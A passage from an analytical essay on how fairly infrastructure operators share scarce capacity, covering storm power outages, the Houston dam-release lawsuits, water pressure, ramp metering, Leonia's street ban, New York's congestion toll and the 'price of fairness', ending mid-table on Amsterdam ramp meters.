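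Coleman and colleagues recorded outages from Entergy's website after Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021. They counted a ZIP code as restored once at most 10 percent of it lacked power. Inland, the median wait was two days longer in ZIP codes with a larger share of Black residents and one day longer in poorer ones. On the coast, waits were longer in richer ZIP codes. None of these differences was statistically significant in tests of the average waits, so the data are weak evidence of unequal treatment by race or income, although Coleman and colleagues call the inequality pervasive.

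Population was the only clear difference. Inland ZIP codes with more people waited 3.5 days longer on average, which seems odd if crews were helping the largest groups first. This may be because a populous ZIP code has more lines to repair before it drops below the 10 percent threshold. A study would have to follow individual circuits and crews to show whether the standard order was responsible.

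Coleman and colleagues also found that the planned cuts in Texas were more unequal than the hurricane outages in Louisiana on one index, but less unequal than those in inland Louisiana on another. Since they used census tracts and phone data for Texas but ZIP codes and utility data for Louisiana, we can't learn much from either comparison about whether operators or hurricanes spread outages more fairly.

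Researchers need several years of data to tell whether the same places keep losing. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* covered 2,447 US counties from 2018 to 2020. Many counties in Louisiana and Arkansas had both high social vulnerability and frequent outages of eight hours or more. *Assessing power disruption distribution, social vulnerabilities, and energy security in Texas counties* found no significant link between vulnerability and the number of disturbances from 2016 to 2020. *A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages* looked at smaller areas and found significant differences between groups of ZIP codes served by one Midwestern utility over about five years. Repeated losses seem real in some regions, but county averages can't show whether the same streets are hit each time. Some researchers have begun building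 fairness into repair schedules, as Sabzi, Lim and colleagues did on simulated grids in *Equitable Power Grid Restoration Considering Decision Maker’s Risk Tolerance*.

### Two sides of a dam in Houston

Floods can make the choice between places starker, because water that an operator keeps away from one neighbourhood has to go somewhere else. After floods in 1929 and 1935, the US Army Corps of Engineers built the Addicks and Barker dams about 17 miles west of Houston to protect the city. The reservoirs behind the dams are usually dry. When heavy rain threatens the city, the Corps closes the gates and lets the reservoirs fill.

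The Corps considered buying all the land that the largest storm it planned for would flood, but bought only the lower part. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Ablan v. US* (2025), it reasoned that the interest it saved each year would exceed the probable damage. This resembles applying the compensation test without compensating anyone, since taxpayers kept the savings and whoever lived on the remaining land bore the risk. The Corps recognised that it would eventually have to flood that land. Developers built on it anyway, and about 14,000 homes stood inside the reservoirs by 2017 (Insurance Journal (2026)). The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that many owners did not know they lived inside a reservoir.

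The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (2026) describes the Corps' rules for operating the dams. Normally, the Corps kept the gates closed for as long as necessary to prevent flooding downstream. It limited the combined release to 2,000 cubic feet per second, because homes downstream could flood above 3,000. If the water reached 101 feet above sea level at Addicks or 95.7 feet at Barker and was still rising, the Corps had to open the gates according to a table based on the water's height and rate of rise. This was meant to protect the dams themselves, whose failure the Corps estimated would put 600,000 lives at risk and cause about $21 billion in damage.

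Hurricane Harvey reached Texas on 25 August 2017 and stalled over Houston for four days, dropping 32 to 35 inches of rain on the land that drains into the reservoirs. The Corps closed the gates. By 27 August the water behind Barker had spread past the government's land, and the water behind Addicks did the same a day later, flooding homes upstream. Around midnight at the start of 28 August, the Corps began the releases the second rule required. They peaked on 30 August at 13,800 cubic feet per second, nearly seven times the normal limit, and flooded homes downstream. One owner measured more than four feet of water in his house. The owners' lawyers estimate that the releases affected nearly 10,000 homes and businesses (Natario (2026), in *Judge sides with homeowners downstream from reservoirs impacted during Hurricane Harvey*).

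Owners on both sides sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The upstream owners won at trial in 2019, and the appeals court upheld that result in December 2025, holding that the government had taken a permanent right to flood their land. The government argued that necessity excused the flooding, but the court replied that the government had known for decades it would happen and had helped some owners by harming others. The court said the Constitution bars "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public should share.

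Judge Loren Smith dismissed the downstream owners' claims in 2020, but the appeals court revived them in 2022. After a trial, Smith ruled in the owners' favour in April 2026. Hoodline (2026) reports that he found the Corps had opened the gates before an actual emergency posed an imminent danger to the dams.

The downstream case also depended on what the flood was compared with. The government argued that these homes would have had even more water if it had never built the dams. The court found that they had more water than if the Corps had kept the gates closed (ELR's *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs* (2026)). Both comparisons could be correct. The dams had protected downstream owners for decades before the system harmed them. Upstream owners got no such protection, and the same rule will flood them again in the next storm of that size, so their claim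 is stronger on grounds of fairness.

Neither ruling shows that the Corps should have shared the water differently. An owner can win such a case even if flooding the land was the best available plan, because the case is about who pays for the damage. Releasing water sooner might have spared some homes upstream, but on 26 August the Corps did not forecast mandatory releases, and by the next day it did. To find out whether another rule would have flooded fewer homes, engineers would have to simulate the storm using only the forecasts available at each hour, and include the rain already filling the bayou downstream.

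Winning in court has not yet brought the upstream owners much money. The trial court awarded six of them a total of $454,535 plus interest, and the appeals court told it to reconsider parts of that sum. The award averages about $76,000 per owner, and paying that much for all 14,000 homes would cost roughly $1.1 billion. However, six properties are too few for a reliable estimate, and some homes flooded worse than others. The courts also refused to let the upstream owners sue as a class, so a family that never filed a claim gets nothing directly from its neighbours' win.

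### Blame in Brisbane, set rates in China

After Brisbane flooded in January 2011, thousands of residents and businesses sued over the operation of the Wivenhoe Dam. They argued that its engineers should have released water earlier, when forecasts warned of heavy rain. In 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held the dam's owner Seqwater, another water company and the state of Queensland liable for negligence. The state and the other company settled for A$440 million, but an appeal court cleared Seqwater in 2021.

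The legal question in Brisbane was whether the engineers had done their job badly, but in Houston the owners could win even though the Corps had followed its manual. The Houston approach is better suited to a dam run by software, because a controller that works as intended can still flood the same suburb every time, and residents who had to prove a mistake would have no claim.

China decides in advance who will flood. It has designated nearly a hundred flood storage areas, mostly farmland and villages, where officials can divert rivers to protect cities. Under national rules issued in 2000, residents receive 50 to 70 percent of the value of an average year's crops and 70 percent of the flood damage to their homes. They don't have to sue or show that anyone made a mistake, which is a large advantage over both other systems. But they can't refuse the flood, and the payment doesn't cover their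 full loss, although a city that escapes billions in damage could surely afford to pay the rest.

### Two hours of water at both ends of the pipe

Even without an emergency, the same places can get better water supply every day. Water loses pressure through friction in pipes and when it flows uphill, so homes far from the source, or above it, tend to have the weakest flow. A shortage makes this much worse in cities that supply water for only a few hours a day, where households store what they can in tanks.

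When a utility cuts everyone's supply hours equally, the whole loss can fall on the homes farthest from the source. Suppose a home near the source has nine times the water pressure of a home at the far end, and each has a 600-litre tank. The flow into an open tank rises roughly with the square root of pressure, so the near home's tank fills three times as fast, say at 300 litres an hour compared with 100. Both tanks fill in six hours of supply. If the utility cuts everyone to two hours, the near home still gets its 600 litres, but the far home gets only 200. This example leaves out the extra pressure at the far end once the near tanks are full.

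An automatic valve could correct this by lowering the pressure where water enters the near district. Utilities already use such valves, often to reduce leaks and burst pipes. If both homes filled at 100 litres an hour and the utility ran the supply for four hours, each would get 400 litres. The total would still be 800 litres, so equal sharing would involve a much smaller loss here than in the two-district example. Real networks are more complicated, because leaks run for longer when the supply stays on, although lower pressure slows them, and some households fit pumps that draw extra water from the main. A utility could instead close the near district's valve for part of the day and supply only the far district.

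Broken equipment and power cuts can also leave people without water. After the Texas storm, Grineski and colleagues estimated that Black households went 57.0 hours without piped water, compared with 31.6 for white households, after adjusting for the same factors as for power. Burst pipes, failed pumps and each home's position on the network could all have contributed, and a household survey can't separate them. A utility could learn more from pressure sensors at the ends of its lines. A timetable records only when the valves were open, so it wouldn't show if one street got 200 litres per home and another got 600 in the same hours.

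## Who gets the queue? Disputes over road congestion

Unlike a house at the far end of a water main, a driver who meets a queue can often take another road. A traffic controller's attempt to shorten one queue may therefore lengthen another, sometimes in a neighbourhood whose residents weren't part of the traffic.

### Why the side street waits

Suppose 20 cars a minute use an avenue and one car a minute arrives on a side street. Each time the light lets the side street go, 18 drivers on the avenue lose 15 seconds each, or 4.5 car-minutes in total. If the side street gets a green light every *T* minutes, its drivers wait *T*/2 minutes on average. The total delay added in each minute is

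4.5/*T* + *T*/2,

which is smallest when *T* is 3.

| Side street goes every | Delay on avenue (car-minutes an hour) | Delay on side street (car-minutes an hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 2 minutes | 135 | 60 | 195 |
| 3 minutes | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 minutes | 67.5 | 120 | 187.5 |

When the total delay for all drivers is as small as possible, the average driver loses 4.5 seconds on the avenue and 90 seconds on the side street. A rule that nobody may wait more than two minutes raises the total by 8 percent. Under that rule, the 60 drivers who use the side street each hour save an average of 30 seconds each, while the 1,200 on the avenue lose an average of just over 2 more seconds each.

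The 2 seconds matter even if nobody would notice them, because a driver who passes 20 such lights loses 45 seconds, which is more than each side-street driver gains at one of them. A better argument for the limit is that it adds little delay and protects the side street if the avenue gets busier. Most people also drive on both kinds of road, so they get back on one trip some of the time they lose on another.

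A *ramp meter* is a traffic light on a freeway on-ramp that lets cars join one or two at a time. It can reduce total delay because a freeway carries fewer cars once it jams. Holding cars at the ramps just before a bottleneck helps most, since nearly all of them are about to drive through it.

Ramp metering tends to favour people who live further out. Suppose the meters save each driver half a minute per mile on the freeway, but someone who joins near the bottleneck waits five minutes at the ramp. That driver loses three minutes on a four-mile trip and gains five on a 20-mile trip. Drivers who join before the first meter gain without waiting.

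### Minnesota switches off its meters

By 2000 Minneapolis and St Paul had about 430 ramp meters, and drivers were complaining about long waits to enter the freeway. Minnesota's transportation department judged the meters by whether the freeways carried more cars at higher speeds, according to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014). It reasoned that if they did, total delay must have fallen. Staff resisted outside analysis but commissioned three university studies to head off a shutdown. Those studies relied on simulations, comparisons with other cities and existing data, so none of them could show a sceptical driver what would happen without the meters.

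Dick Day, the Republican leader in the state senate, campaigned to switch the meters off, and in 2000 the legislature ordered a test. The department hired consultants to collect data for five weeks with the meters on and six weeks with them off. Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, say the whole shutdown lasted eight weeks.

Without ramp meters, traffic volume on the freeways fell by 9 percent, the number of vehicles they could carry at peak times by 14 percent and speeds by 7 percent, according to U.S. DOT's *Source References*, a summary of the results. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) reported that peak-period crashes on metered freeways and ramps rose by 26 percent. It also found that rear-end crashes rose by 15 percent and sideswipes by 200 percent. That makes sense, because a meter spaces out merging cars. The estimated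 benefits of metering were 15 times its costs, and 80 percent of drivers wanted the meters back.

The department had been right that the meters saved time overall, but they may have lengthened the trips of many drivers who complained. With the meters off, speeds were 7 percent lower, so a 20-minute stretch of freeway would take about 21 and a half minutes. On those average figures, anyone who had been waiting more than a minute and a half to join the freeway would have got to work sooner with the meters off. Zhang and Levinson found that the meters helped long trips more than short ones. The meters also made travel times more predictable, a benefit worth about 37 percent as much as the shorter average time.

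When Minnesota turned the meters back on, the new controller was designed to keep waits below four minutes at ordinary ramps and two minutes at ramps from one freeway to another. The objective was still to reduce congestion, now subject to these limits.

The constraint tends to take effect when the freeway is busiest. Suppose 12 cars a minute arrive at a ramp and the freeway has room for 8. The queue grows by 4 cars a minute, so after eight minutes it holds 32 cars and the next driver faces a four-minute wait. The controller then has to raise the release rate towards 12 a minute, even though the extra cars may jam the freeway.

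U.S. DOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports a follow-up on four test corridors, where freeway speeds fell by 5 to 10 percent between 2000 and 2001, about as much as during the shutdown. The new limit could explain part of the drop, but so could traffic growth or roadworks, and a comparison of two years can't separate them. U.S. DOT also reports that support for removing the meters altogether fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent. Some lost speed was probably worth accepting, since the legislature had switched the meters off once and could do it again.

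### Shortcuts to a bridge

A navigation app usually looks for the fastest route for each driver. It leaves out the delay the driver causes others, and the noise and danger for residents along the route. Drivers keep turning off the main road until the back streets are just as slow, which can happen long after those streets have become unpleasant to live on.

A shortcut helps drivers as a group only if it avoids the bottleneck. Suppose 1,000 cars are queuing for a bridge that 100 can cross each minute, and an app leads the last 200 through a nearby town to the front. Those 200 drivers save eight minutes each, or 1,600 minutes in total. The other 800 each wait two minutes longer, which also comes to 1,600. The bridge carries no more cars, and the town has 200 extra cars passing through it.

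Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps such as Waze for sending thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had 18 officers (WNYC, *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners*, 2018). In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 streets during rush hours to anyone who didn't live or have business there. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

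*Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that traffic got calmer. But shops lost customers, and within a month Leonia was replacing its signs with friendlier ones. The borough's lawyer later told News 12 that it had never enforced the ban. Much of the effect may have come from the apps, which showed the streets as closed to outsiders.

Jacqueline Rosa sued over the side-street ban because she drove through Leonia on her way home to Edgewater. She wasn't going to the bridge, and the side streets let her avoid the queue for it. The ban took useful road space away from drivers like her, while it mostly stopped drivers heading to the bridge from overtaking one another.

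New Jersey's transportation department joined the case, and in August 2018 a judge struck the ban down because the closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had never obtained the state's approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The judge also ordered Leonia to tell the app companies that its streets were open again. State law gives neighbouring towns less protection, since a town only has to notify them when its traffic rules affect their roads.

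In October Bariso refused to suspend that ruling while Leonia sought approval for a new version of its ban. He wrote that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier" and that the many drivers passing through would suffer more from a ban. His reasoning was close to adding up everyone's lost minutes. It left out much of what residents stood to gain, including less noise, safer streets and roads that children could cross.

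Leonia had already passed two replacement ordinances, one for the streets that met state roads and one for the rest. Kelcie Ralph, a planning professor at Rutgers, suggested narrower streets, one-way sections and barriers that would make the shortcut too slow for an app to choose (*Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018)). These measures treat residents and outsiders alike, though they slow residents on every trip.

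The case is weak evidence of how much traffic navigation apps divert. Rowe's figure was an official's estimate, and drivers had used Leonia as a shortcut for decades before Waze existed. Traffic counts before, during and after the months when the apps showed the streets as closed would have been far more useful. Much better evidence on diverted traffic comes from across the river, where New York gave drivers a new reason to change their routes.

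### New York puts a price on Manhattan

Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter the part of Manhattan at or below 60th Street at peak times. Drivers who stay on the highways along the two rivers don't pay. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the toll and spends the money on its public transport.

Vehicle entries into New York's toll zone from January to October 2025 were 11 percent lower than the MTA would have expected without the toll, according to its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). Speeds in the zone and on the riverside highways rose 4.6 percent from a year earlier, and morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose 23 percent. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimate that speeds in the zone rose 11 percent. They used Google Maps data and compared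 speeds with those expected without the toll, a better test than comparing them with the year before.

They also found that traffic sped up outside the zone, particularly on roads drivers use to reach it. Someone who stops driving to Midtown from Queens frees up road space in Queens too. On a crowded road, removing a few cars can raise speeds a lot. Each untolled trip gained only a little, but there were so many that together they accounted for most of the benefit to drivers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), valued the gain to drivers at at least $14.3 million a week, not counting anything the toll money bought.

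That version also looked at income, and Nova SBE Public Policy Institute (2025) reports that speeds rose most, if anything, in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. Faster roads benefit people who drive there, but a household beside a highway may care more about how many trucks pass by.

### Did the traffic move to the Bronx?

Before the toll began, the MTA's own environmental assessment predicted that some drivers would go around Manhattan and that the South Bronx would be among the places most affected. The area already had several highways and very high rates of childhood asthma. The MTA later compared weekday traffic in spring 2024 and spring 2025:

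| Road | All vehicles | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway | −7.4% | −4.3% |
| Major Deegan Expressway, South Bronx | −7.1% | −9.2% |
| Trans-Manhattan Expressway | +1.2% | −2.2% |
| Brooklyn-Queens Expressway | −5.0% | −10.2% |
| FDR Drive at Market Slip | +3.2% | Not allowed |
| Van Wyck Expressway, Queens | −0.2% | −7.4% |

Total traffic fell on both Bronx highways, where residents had feared it would rise. The truck figures are less reassuring. Planners expected the toll to have no effect on the Van Wyck, yet truck traffic there fell by 7.4 percent, so something else was probably reducing it across the city. With that drop as the baseline, the Cross Bronx and Trans-Manhattan expressways had more trucks than expected, and the Major Deegan had slightly fewer. The MTA counted vehicles on only a few weekdays each spring, so differences of a few percentage points could be due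 to chance.

South Bronx Unite, a community group that opposed the toll, points out in *Congestion Pricing in the South Bronx* that traffic rose in 2025 on eight of the MTA's ten bridges and tunnels. The RFK Bridge, which connects the Bronx, Manhattan and Queens, had 360,000 more crossings, or about 1,000 more a day. The group accepts that these figures can't show whether the toll caused the increases.

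The fullest study of air pollution is the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), published in August. Its researchers used the Van Wyck site, the weather and earlier trends to predict what pollution would have been without the toll, and compared this with a full year of measurements. They found no significant effect in the zone or at the highway sites outside it, except near the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, where levels of one pollutant improved less than they expected.

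Columbia University researchers and South Bronx Unite reached a different conclusion using 19 community sensors that measure fine particles (PM2.5). The average level rose by 0.22 micrograms per cubic metre after the toll began. Four sensors near major highways showed significant increases of up to 1.29, while two showed significant decreases. The lead researcher said the team had adjusted for weather, hour and season (Liebman, in *South Bronx study shows slight increase in air pollution post-congestion pricing*). Those adjustments might not account for the Canadian wildfire smoke that reached the city in June and July 2025, so a comparison site would help isolate the toll's effect.

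The Health Department has the stronger method for judging whether the toll caused a change, but the community network has more sensors in the South Bronx. Both could be right if pollution rose on a few blocks and stayed level elsewhere. Either way, the toll's effect would be hard to detect, because traffic produces about 14 percent of the city's PM2.5 emissions, and 10 percent more traffic everywhere would raise them by only about 1.4 percent.

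Newsday reports that Cornell University researchers found a 22 percent fall in daily peaks of particle pollution after the toll began. Removing every vehicle would cut the city's PM2.5 emissions by only about 14 percent, so by the same arithmetic a toll that reduced entries by 11 percent seems unlikely to have caused the whole fall, even if traffic matters more at the worst hour of the day. In January 2026 the MTA put the 22 percent figure in the headline of an announcement, MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), although its own evaluation that month found no significant change in PM2.5.

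Large harm to the Bronx is therefore unlikely, and total traffic on its main highways seems to have fallen. A small increase in truck traffic or pollution near particular roads is still possible. Year-round truck counts would help more than further debate about citywide averages.

### What happened to the promised remedies

The MTA and its partners promised $100 million over five years to 13 communities that already had high pollution and might get more truck traffic. They committed to spending it whether or not the traffic came. That is fairer than making residents prove harm first, given how hard a small effect is to measure. By the January 2026 evaluation, the work had reached this stage:

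| Measure | Budget | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner refrigeration units for trucks at Hunts Point market | $15 million | First unit delivered in December 2025, of up to 1,000 |
| Asthma centre and school programme | $20 million | Hiring about to start, centre's services due in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Parks and green space | $25 million | Planning |
| Charging stations for electric trucks | $20 million | Planning |
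| Trees and shrubs beside highways | $10 million | Planning |
| Air filters in schools | $10 million | Planning |

A year after drivers began paying, $65 million of the $100 million was still in planning. The MTA kept two other promises on time, both of which needed only a change to the toll. It cut the overnight rate by 75 percent to give trucks less reason to go around Manhattan, and it charged drivers who looped on the FDR Drive to avoid the toll. In May 2026 the Health Department announced $20 million from the MTA for childhood asthma in the Bronx (Smart Cities Dive).

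South Bronx Unite also objects to how the money is divided. Hunts Point and Mott Haven are due to receive $23.9 million, including $15 million for the refrigeration units. An earlier city scheme replaced only 68 units in four years. The draft plan included air filters for five of the area's roughly 34 schools and nothing for parks, although every other Bronx community on the list got park money.

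A lack of money doesn't explain the delay. The promised $100 million comes to $20 million a year, while the toll brought in $468 million after running costs in its first ten months. The MTA has to spend most of that on public transport. This also helps the Bronx, where the projects include lifts at several subway stations. But a lift doesn't compensate a family for dirtier air at home, and the air filters should have been ready before the toll began.

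### The toll in court

Some suburban governments argued that the toll treated their residents unfairly. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected two counties' claims that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). Suburban drivers do pay towards a transit system that many of them rarely use, though the MTA also runs commuter trains. Those who keep driving get a faster trip for their money. The toll is hardest to justify for people on low incomes who have no practical train or bus. They can get half off the daytime toll, but only after their first ten trips each month.

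The Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval of New York's congestion toll in February 2025. Judge Lewis Liman ruled against it in March 2026, and the government appealed in June (Colon (2026), in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). The government argues that the case belongs in a different court and that an agency can revoke an approval when its priorities change. On 18 November the administration offered other cities $100 million in grants for reducing congestion, and listed tolls like New York's among the projects they could propose (Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

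The appeal was still undecided on 30 November, according to *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026). If the toll stays in place, the peak charge will rise to $12 in 2028, which will give drivers of trucks and cars more reason to go around Manhattan. The MTA's next required evaluation is due early that year, probably too soon to show where they went.

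## How much total benefit does sharing cost?

Engineers who favor maximizing total benefit warn that sharing scarce capacity more evenly leaves people with less overall. The size of that loss matters because a council that would never give up a fifth of its electricity for equality might be willing to give up a hundredth.

The *price of fairness* is the share of the greatest possible total benefit that an operator loses by using a more equal rule. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, defined it as (*U* − *F*)/*U*, where *U* is the largest total and *F* is the total under the fairer rule. In the two-district example, *U* is 50:

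| Rule | Near | Far | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness | 30 | 15 | 45 | 10% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 24 | 18 | 42 | 16% |
| Maximin | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20% |

The same loss is a larger percentage when measured as unmet demand. The districts want 80 units in total, so equal shares raise the shortfall from 30 to 40, or by a third. Studies of power cuts often report losses this way, and readers who compare such a figure with a price of fairness will overestimate the loss from sharing.

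The calculation also assumes that a unit is worth the same everywhere. If a unit were worth 1.5 times as much in Far, the first plan would be worth 55 and the last 50, so equal shares would reduce the total benefit by only 9 percent. If it were worth twice as much there, equal shares would not reduce the total at all.

The baseline is also doubtful because the places involved may not accept it. Bertsimas and colleagues took up the subject partly because of American air traffic, where delays cost airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had worked out schedules that would cut the total cost, but most went unused, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off. An operator who compares a fair plan with one that nobody will accept overstates how much benefit is lost by being fair.

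### How high the price can go

Bertsimas and colleagues proved upper limits on the price under two conditions. Each party must have the same maximum benefit, meaning the most it could get if the operator favoured it alone. The operator must also be able to mix any two plans, for instance by using each half the time. With *N* parties, the price is then at most

1 − (2√*N* − 1)/*N* for proportional fairness, and

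1 − 4*N*/(*N* + 1)² for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, in its extended form for larger groups.

| Number of parties | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) has since lowered the first figure for two parties to 6.7 percent.

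The losses in the two-district example, 10 and 16 percent, exceed these limits because Near can use 40 units while Far can receive at most 30. Suppose Near could use only 30. The largest total would then be 45, with 30 for Near and 15 for Far. Proportional fairness would pick the same plan and lose nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give each district 20 and lose 5 of the 45 units, which is exactly the 11.1 percent limit.

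Now suppose Near wants 40 units again. The largest possible total rises to 50, because that plan gives Near all 10 of the extra units it wants. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Near only 4 of them, so the total under that rule rises from 40 to 42. The total under proportional fairness stays at 45. Both rules fall further behind the largest total, although neither produces a smaller total than before.

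*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also covers parties with unequal maximum benefits. For maxima of 40 and 30, its formulas limit the loss of total benefit to about 13.5 percent under proportional fairness and exactly 16 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The two-district example is therefore the worst case for that rule. If one party's maximum were far larger than the other's, both limits would approach 50 percent.

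A city with 20 districts would reach the limit of 60 or 82 percent only if its network were unusual. One of Bertsimas and colleagues' examples is a data network in which some connections use a single link and others need every link. The smallest version has two links that can each carry 1 unit, one short connection on each link, and two long connections that cross both. The largest possible total is 2, with everything going to the short connections. Proportional fairness gives each short connection half a unit and each long one a quarter, so the total is 1.5, a loss of 25 percent. With ten links and 100 connections, 90 of which cross every link, the loss reaches 81 percent.

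Dividing a city more finely doesn't have this effect by itself. Suppose Near and Far are each split into ten equal neighbourhoods, so that all 20 want 4 units. Proportional fairness gives every neighbourhood 3 units of capacity, which still delivers 30 units to Near and 15 to Far, a loss of 10 percent from the largest possible total. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives every neighbourhood half of what it wants, because any single one could have received its full 4 units. Near and Far then get 20 units each, a loss of 20 percent. Both losses are far below the limits for 20 parties, so a city can't estimate its own loss by counting its districts.

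The limits also fail when an operator can't mix plans. Suppose either of two parties would get a benefit of 1 from a whole resource but almost nothing from half of it. Splitting it equally would lose nearly all of that benefit. Taking turns avoids the loss, provided each party can bear going without during the other's turn.

### Remote places that use a lot of capacity

The price depends heavily on how much more capacity one place uses than another. Changing the 2 units of capacity that Far uses per unit delivered, with everything else the same, gives these prices:

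| Capacity used per unit in Far | Largest total | Proportional fairness | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 44 | 18% | 29% | 55% |
| 10 | 42 | 21% | 34% | 74% |

However bad Far's line gets, proportional fairness never reduces total benefit by more than 25 percent here, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule never by more than 40 percent. Far gets no more than 30 of the 60 units of capacity under the first rule and 36 under the second. Under maximin, Far's share keeps growing as its line gets worse. An operator using maximin on a network with a few very remote customers should probably limit the capacity it gives them, or supply them another way, such as with batteries.

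In Pollack and colleagues' simulation of burying power lines in Texas, many of the lines in the centre and west of the state would cost more than $100 million each to bury. One of them could use more than a tenth of the $1 billion budget and help relatively few people. Protecting the worst-hit group raised unserved demand by about half, from 0.33 to 0.49 percent of total demand, but reduced the total power delivered by less than 0.2 percent.

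Neither figure is misleading if the reader knows what it measures. But people who lose power feel the unserved demand, so a utility shouldn't quote only the smaller figure.

### When many plans are almost as good

In Fang and colleagues' 2024 simulation of power cuts, a strict limit on inequality reduced total benefit only slightly. It moved some of the cuts from the three buses (grid connection points) that had borne them all to buses that had lost no power, and it raised total cost by 1.27 percent. The grid shed only about one megawatt more and still delivered well over 400, so sharing the cuts reduced the power delivered by roughly 0.2 percent.

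Sharing probably reduced the total benefit so little because the grid was short of generation. Apart from small differences in transmission losses, cutting a megawatt in one place freed a megawatt for another, much as in the first row of the table above. The result is a poor guide to an emergency like the one in New Orleans, where moving the cuts away from the overloaded line would have cut off more people.

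Utilities in dry regions switch off power lines in dangerous weather because a live line can start a wildfire. They typically switch off every line above a fixed risk threshold. But Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) point out in *Sharing the Load* that many combinations of lines would remove about the same total risk while blacking out different communities.

Their software plans one day at a time. It first finds the plan with the best balance between fire risk and lost power. It then looks for a fairer plan whose fire risk is at most a small percentage higher. It judges fairness by a running total of the power each bus has lost, in which older losses can count for less. One version minimizes the largest of these totals, so a community that lost power on Monday has some protection against losing it again on Thursday.

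Kody and colleagues simulated the most severe part of the 2021 fire season on a standard test grid set in the southwestern United States, using real California demand data and fire risk forecasts. Their method moves power cuts from the buses (grid nodes) that have already lost the most power to others that have lost less. This spread the outages much more evenly than planning that ignored fairness, with limited effects on the system as a whole.

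Some versions also shed power unnecessarily, perhaps because software that tries to narrow the gap between places can do so by levelling down.

*Fairness as an Investment* (2026) studies virtual power plants, companies that draw energy from many customers' equipment and manage it as if it were one power station. Limiting how unevenly a company draws on its customers reduces the total energy it gets only if the customers it turns to instead have too little to spare. Suppose a company needs 10 kilowatt-hours from two homes and may take at most 2 more from one than from the other. If the second home can spare 6, the company can take 5 from each. If the second can spare only 3, the company can take at most 5 from the first, for a total of 8. In the paper's model, spreading requests more evenly also increases the amount that customers make available, so a limit that reduces the total today may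 make up for the loss later.

*Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, a review, found that the network company usually bears the loss from sharing, through higher operating costs or less renewable power. Customers in good locations also lose out when the operator turns their solar panels down so that homes at the end of the line can export more. The review found that few studies calculate the size of these losses.

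### Fairer signals in Esslingen

Several recent traffic studies report that fairer designs improved total performance instead of reducing it. This is possible only if the baseline controller fell short of the largest possible total, so the fairer design may simply be a better controller overall.

In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) simulated an afternoon peak at five junctions in Esslingen, Germany. Their baseline was reconstructed from SCOOT and SCATS, traffic-signal systems whose exact workings are commercial secrets. Those systems give more green time to whichever approach is closest to full. The new version reduces that bonus as vehicles on the other approaches build up total waiting time. This penalty rises exponentially, so long waits count for much more than short ones.

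Across 20 runs, traffic flow rose by 2.4 percent and speed by 6.4 percent, and average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds. Median delay fell more for drivers from the main road (from 115 to 98 seconds) than for drivers from the side streets (from 138 to 129). The gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 31 seconds, even though the change was meant to help the side streets.

In a more detailed breakdown in the same paper, the average delay instead rises from 135 to 143 seconds for main-road drivers and from 141 to 144 for the others, so both groups lose but the gap between them shrinks. An overall average can't be lower than both groups' averages, so either the two sets of figures cover different vehicles or runs, or one set is wrong. Until Riehl and colleagues explain the difference, the study is weak evidence on who gained, and the improvement in total delay is uncertain too.

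They tested a second change, which ends a green light early when a vehicle has just arrived at a red one and faces a long wait. The main road gets the lost seconds back in the next cycle. Flow stayed about the same, and delays became slightly more equal across drivers.

### Ramps around Amsterdam

The same research group tested a fairer way to run ramp meters on Amsterdam's 32-kilometre ring road, with 20 on-ramps. A common controller called ALINEA lets more cars in when the freeway just past the ramp has room, and fewer when it is crowded. Each ramp acts alone, so some can develop very long queues. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (Riehl, Badissi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that pulls each ramp's entry rate towards the average of its neighbours' rates, with nearer ramps counting for more.

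The version with the lowest total delay used three neighbours on each side:

| | No meters | ALINEA | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
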